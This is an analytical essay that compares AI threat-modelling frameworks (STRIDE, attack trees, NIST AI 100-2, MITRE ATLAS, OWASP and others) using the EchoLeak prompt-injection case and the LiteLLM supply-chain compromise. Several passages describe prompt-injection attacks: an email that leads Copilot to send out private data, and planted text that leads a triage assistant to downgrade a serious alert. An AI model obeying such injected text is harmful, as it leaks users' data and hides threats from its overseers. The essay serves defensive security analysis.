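Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999, and its six categories haven't changed since. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's parts, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries it crosses, then checks each part for:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data or code
- repudiation, or denying an action that no record can prove
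- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one shouldn't have

STRIDE is thorough because it makes people look at the dull parts of a system. A diagram of LiteLLM that included its release process would have shown an outside program, the Trivy scanner, on the same side of the trust boundary as the publishing passwords. But many teams would draw only the product they sell, and STRIDE can't help with parts the diagram omits.

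STRIDE fits AI less well. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modelling was developed for software that behaves predictably, whereas an AI system may treat outside text as an instruction. An email that redirects an assistant doesn't alter any stored data or code, so an analyst checking for tampering could easily miss it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an article for the security company NCC Group, recommends treating the language model itself as a possible threat actor and denying it anything an attacker shouldn't have. An analyst following that advice would draw a trust boundary between the model and the employee's files on Copilot's diagram, and would probably find EchoLeak's route under elevation of privilege.

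Some manipulations are hard to place under any of the six headings. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants text in material the assistant retrieves, which leads it to downgrade a serious alert, so no human analyst sees the alert. The attacker hasn't stolen a password, broken into a server or changed a database. The paper argues that testers have no agreed standard for calling this a successful attack. It proposes that an attack succeeds if the attacker can feasibly make the AI violate an operational objective (here, accurate sorting) under a stated threat model.

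### Attack trees: by what combinations can an attacker reach a goal?

An attack tree, a method the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in a 1999 article, starts from the attacker's goal. The analyst writes that goal at the top, the ways to reach it below, and the ways to achieve each of those on the next level down. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others must all succeed.

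In Schneier's example, a burglar wants to open a safe. Cutting it open costs $10,000, bribing someone for the combination costs $20,000 and picking the lock costs $30,000. Eavesdropping costs $60,000 because the burglar has to listen to a conversation ($20,000) and get the owner to mention the combination ($40,000). The attacker pays for every branch when all of them are necessary, but only for the cheapest when any one will do. So if the owner buys a safe that nobody can cut open, a burglary costs only $10,000 more, however much the owner paid for the safe.

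Most branches of EchoLeak's attack tree are steps the attacker had to complete. The theft required all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta (private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out), so a defender could have stopped it by removing any one. The chain of bypasses that Reddy and Gujral describe adds more necessary steps. A tree for compromising LiteLLM has more alternatives near the top, because any program or person able to use the publishing credentials gives the attacker a separate way in.

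Attack trees are the only one of the five frameworks with an obvious place for the attacker's costs. Schneier also suggested judging the branches separately for each kind of attacker, since attackers differ in money, skill and willingness to take risks. A tree contains only the routes its author thought of, and the costs are usually guesses that depend on what the attacker already has. TeamPCP, the group behind the March compromise, was already inside Trivy when it reached LiteLLM, so a tree that assumed an attacker starting with no access would have overestimated the group's costs.

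### NIST AI 100-2: what kind of attack is it?

NIST published the current edition of AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks on AI, in March 2025. AI 100-2 classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, the attacker's goal, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. An index gives each kind of attack a number. For generative AI, the index has five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain.

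This gives researchers a common language, but the scheme is less complete for generative AI than for predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). The generative AI chapter has sections only on stages, goals and capabilities, and lacks the predictive AI chapter's section on what the attacker knows.

"Goal" here also means only the property the attacker violates, such as privacy, and not the reason for violating it. A spy and a blackmailer who take the same files therefore have the same goal. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the organisation.

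### MITRE ATLAS: which techniques have people used?

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began ATLAS in 2020. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its much larger catalogue of how hackers break into ordinary computer systems. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK lists 227 techniques and 178 hacking groups for company networks alone, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

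ATLAS has tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step), techniques (how they do it), mitigations and case studies. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, such as getting into a system, stealing passwords and moving between systems. The other two are specific to AI. They are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on.

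The catalogue changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and by July 2026 the case study numbering had reached 68. Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it.

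These labels describe the evidence on record, not how hard a technique is. ATLAS rates reading a target's technical blog as only "feasible" because nobody has documented an attacker doing it, even though anyone can.

ATLAS marks each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 25 most recent in the July release, 19 are exercises by researchers and six are incidents. In two of those six, the malicious text or code apparently didn't work. ATLAS is therefore better evidence of what researchers have shown to be possible than of what attackers usually do.

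### OWASP's lists: which weaknesses matter most?

OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the ten most serious web application weaknesses, published its first list for language-model applications in 2023. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and supply chain weaknesses. A separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, starts with agent goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do.

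A list of ten is short enough for a busy developer to read, and that is probably its greatest advantage. But volunteers rank the weaknesses for applications in general, so the ranking can't reflect one company's priorities. A company whose chatbot has no access to private data, for example, might care much more about its supply chain than about prompt injection.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* also objects that sorting threats by type doesn't show which component is vulnerable or how long the attack takes. An injected instruction might work at once, or sit in an agent's memory for weeks, where a filter on new input can't catch it. The survey sorts 116 papers into a grid of seven system layers and four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. One person did the sorting, so the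 exact counts are uncertain. OWASP's list for agents partly answers the objection with a separate entry for poisoned memory.

### The two incidents side by side

ATLAS and OWASP have both published classifications of EchoLeak. The other entries below follow from each framework's own definitions.

| Framework | EchoLeak | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Incentive and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Information disclosure; elevation of privilege, because a stranger's email gains an employee's access | Spoofing of the publisher; tampering with the package; disclosure of customers' keys | No place for either |
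| Attack tree | Needs private data, the attacker's text and a way out, all together | Needs any one route to the publishing credentials, then customers who install the new version | Cost, if the analyst can estimate it; incentive only by considering each attacker separately |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Privacy compromise through indirect prompt injection, on a model in use | Supply chain attack, but no entry that fits | Goal means the property violated; no cost |
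| MITRE ATLAS | Published case study, marked as an exercise | No case study by July 2026; closest is a malicious package that imitated part of PyTorch | Names the attacker; no field for motive or cost |
| OWASP | Published example of agent goal hijack; also fits prompt injection | Supply chain, on both lists | No place for either |

EchoLeak is easy to classify in every framework, but LiteLLM is hard to classify in the two that are most specific to AI. *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) labels the incident a supply chain attack, and NIST's index has a supply chain heading. But the only entry under that heading is model poisoning, and TeamPCP didn't touch a model. In the closest ATLAS case study, a malicious package gets onto the victim's machine, collects sensitive data and sends it out. That describes what happened to LiteLLM's customers but not how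 the attackers got from a security scanner to LiteLLM.

Security companies have instead used ATT&CK, the catalogue for ordinary systems. Aviatrix, which sells cloud security, lists the compromise of development tools and the theft of stored credentials among the techniques, and Trend Micro has also published a mapping to ATT&CK. An AI company that consults only AI-specific frameworks could therefore prepare well for attacks like EchoLeak, which has no known victims, but badly for attacks like the one on LiteLLM, which is known to have had victims.

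The last column matters more for setting priorities. A foreign ministry and a small bakery that both use Copilot would get the same entries for EchoLeak, although a spy would want only the ministry's data. The table also leaves out how easily an attacker could reuse a working EchoLeak email, which determines how many organisations they would target. The frameworks are good for describing an attack that somebody has already thought of. To decide which attack to worry about first, a team has to add its own judgement of who would gain from each one and what resources they would need.

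### Do academic threat models describe real attackers?

Researchers who design attacks on AI must make assumptions about the attacker, and critics think they often assume too much. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. A gradient measures how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. Computing one exactly requires access to the model's internals, which most attackers don't have. The researchers draw on three case studies from practice and a review of research from leading security conferences, and they recommend that threat models be precise and take the attacker's costs into account.

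Three ATLAS case studies illustrate the difference. In the first, a research team fooled a face identification service by building a stand-in model, using it to optimise a visual pattern and printing the result. In the second, criminals got past a tax system's face check with photos from an online black market and ready-made software, then sent out false invoices. In the third, a man got some fraudulent benefit claims through an identity check with forged licences that showed him wearing wigs.

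Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) tested the criticism more systematically in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether the threat models behind the six most studied attacks held for their systems. All six applied to some systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had access to information that companies seldom expose. The academic attacks therefore probably get more attention than their frequency warrants.

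Powerful attackers are still worth studying. Crude attacks are easier to notice, so records of past incidents overrepresent them. A defence that survives an attacker who knows everything will also survive one who knows less, whereas a test against today's fraudsters may be out of date once they improve. Attackers can also compute gradients if the victim uses a model whose weights anyone can download.

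Attackers may also use simple methods because they are cheaper. Suppose a crude trick costs $10 per attempt and works 5% of the time, and each success is worth $500. The attacker makes an average profit of $15 per attempt. A sophisticated method costs $50,000 to develop, then works 95% of the time at no further cost, so each attempt brings in an average of $475. The sophisticated method becomes more profitable only after about 109 attempts, so a fraudster targeting 10,000 victims would earn more from it, but one targeting 20 would earn more from the crude trick. If AI cuts the development cost to $5,000, the threshold falls to about 11 attempts, and the sophisticated method becomes more profitable for both fraudsters.

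This supports the recommendation of Apruzzese and colleagues more than it supports their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". Real attackers may well compute gradients once it becomes cheap enough, and a threat model that includes the attacker's costs would show roughly when.

### Starting from what the defender wants to protect

Other critics think analysts shouldn't begin with attacks. In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel object that a team using ATLAS has to check, for each attack, whether every step is possible in its product. New attacks appear constantly, and each requires another analysis. Companies also build on other people's models and datasets, which they often can't inspect.

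They propose starting from assets, the things an attacker might want to read, change or disable. They list eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- explanations of outputs
- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for validating or monitoring a model
- the results of that validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters (settings such as the model's size and how it learns)

For each flaw in the product, the team records which of nine powers it would give an attacker over each asset, from reading the entire asset to only observing how often the system uses it. The team can then check any new attack against these records without repeating the work.

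Power over one component usually gives an attacker weaker power over the whole system. In EchoLeak, the attacker fully controlled one email, which let them add to the model's input and so influence its output. A team that had recorded "strangers can add to the input" would have understood most of the attack before anyone published it, which seems to me the best argument for the approach.

The method handles the LiteLLM incident less well. Passwords and access keys, which TeamPCP was after, aren't among the eight types. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues intend their method to extend an ordinary threat model, which should cover keys, so this is a gap only for a team that uses the AI part alone. A harder problem is that something's value to its owner may differ from its value to an attacker. The scanner was a free tool that LiteLLM's developers could have replaced in an afternoon, but TeamPCP used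 it to reach everything else.

Microsoft also advises teams to "start with assets, not attacks", and counts abstract things such as users' trust as assets. It then asks who the adversary is, what they want and how the system could help them. But it rejects the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It advises teams to set priorities by impact instead, and to use likelihood only to choose the type of response.

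The example isn't really an argument against multiplying likelihood by impact. If a product handles three billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 3,000 times a day, and multiplying the harm by 3,000 gives the right daily total. The mistake is to multiply the harm by one in a million, which gives only the expected harm per interaction. For attacks, the rate per interaction is also misleading because an attacker who finds the rare input will send it every time. Ranking by impact alone avoids both errors, but a team with ten catastrophic risks and money to address three would have no way to choose between them.

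### Scoring what each attacker could do

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is meant to rank risks for a particular system without requiring its owner to be an expert in attacks on AI. The owner chooses a threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system. Typical questions are how easily the actor could manipulate the model's inputs and how serious a wrong answer would be. The owner answers the questions about security and impact on a scale from zero to one.

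FRAME does the rest automatically. It matches the answers to a prepared list of attacks and the conditions each one needs. It then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments and combines feasibility, success rate and impact into a score for each attack. Because the questionnaire covers one threat actor at a time, an attack can rank high for an employee and low for a stranger, which is an improvement on a list that is the same for everyone.

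The success rates are the weakest part. They come from the academic literature, so if Apruzzese and Grosse are right, many of them apply to attackers with unusual knowledge and may be too high for ordinary ones. The rates may also be too low, because many published tests used a fixed set of attacks instead of an attacker who adapts, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The questionnaire also depends on what the owner understands. Before EchoLeak, if a manager had been asked how easily an outsider could manipulate Copilot's input, they might have answered "not at all", since outsiders have no account. The attack that worked would then have received a low score. Rating what a threat actor could do also leaves open whether they would choose to do it.

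### Leaving intent out

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, published in October 2026, goes furthest in the other direction by ignoring attackers' plans so that two auditors with the same evidence get the same result. An auditor inspects files such as build logs and lists of dependencies, and scores each security control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules, based on the mitigations in ATLAS, turn these scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique.

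This is attractive for an audit because a company can't improve its score by persuading the auditor that nobody would attack it, and a customer can compare this year's result with last year's. Developers like LiteLLM's also don't have to guess who might attack them.

The paper tested the tool on five open-source projects by setting a group of controls to the highest score. The overall index fell by 7% for KServe, a system for running models, and by 18% for a project called Cassava Example, but the worst remaining technique was as feasible as before. An attacker who adapts will look for that technique, so the fall in the index may be a poor measure of how much safer the projects became.

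The paper also proves that strengthening a control can never make a technique look more feasible. This is a sensible rule for most controls, but one of the improvements tested in the paper was adding security scans to the build process, and in March attackers got into LiteLLM through a security scan. The tool also checks for fixed versions and other supply chain protections, which might have exposed the problem. Still, the rule that a scanner can only help is an assumption about attackers, even though the tool is described as making none about their intent.

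Reproducibility also has a limited meaning here, because people still choose the scoring rules, decide which controls count towards which mitigation and set the impact of each technique (the paper kept impact constant in the hardening test). Two auditors who make different choices will get different results, even though each result is reproducible. This is still better than relying on a consultant's unstated judgements, because others can read the choices and dispute them. It would be sensible to use the tool to check defences, and a separate estimate of attackers' intent, with its uncertainty stated, to decide which results to spend money on first.

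### Does threat modelling work?

Most of the evidence is about whether people can use a method, not whether they suffer fewer attacks afterwards. Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications and found that its results agreed closely with experts' analysis. This shows that the tool can save experts time, but not that the experts were right about the attackers.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a software system. About a fifth of the threats the students reported were wrong, and they missed roughly two-thirds of those they should have found. Experienced analysts would presumably do better, but many small AI companies have nobody more experienced than a good master's student.

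The most encouraging result comes from New York City's cyber defence agency, where Stevens, Votipka and colleagues trained 25 staff in a threat-modelling method adapted from military planning (*The Battle for New York*, 2018). A month later, 20 of them were using it regularly. After 120 days, measures the staff designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts and dealt with three flaws in public servers.

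The study had no comparison group, so some of those attempts might have failed anyway. Attackers who were blocked may also have got in elsewhere. The method wasn't one of the five frameworks, and the systems weren't AI. But the study did measure an effect on real attackers, which the evaluations of FRAME and the ATLAS-based tool did not.

One way to compare the frameworks is to give teams the design of Copilot, or of LiteLLM's release process, as it stood before the incident, assign each team a different framework, and see how many find the attack route. This would be quicker than counting successful attacks on AI companies, which would take years and miss undetected ones, but it would be hard to recruit security analysts who have never heard of either case.
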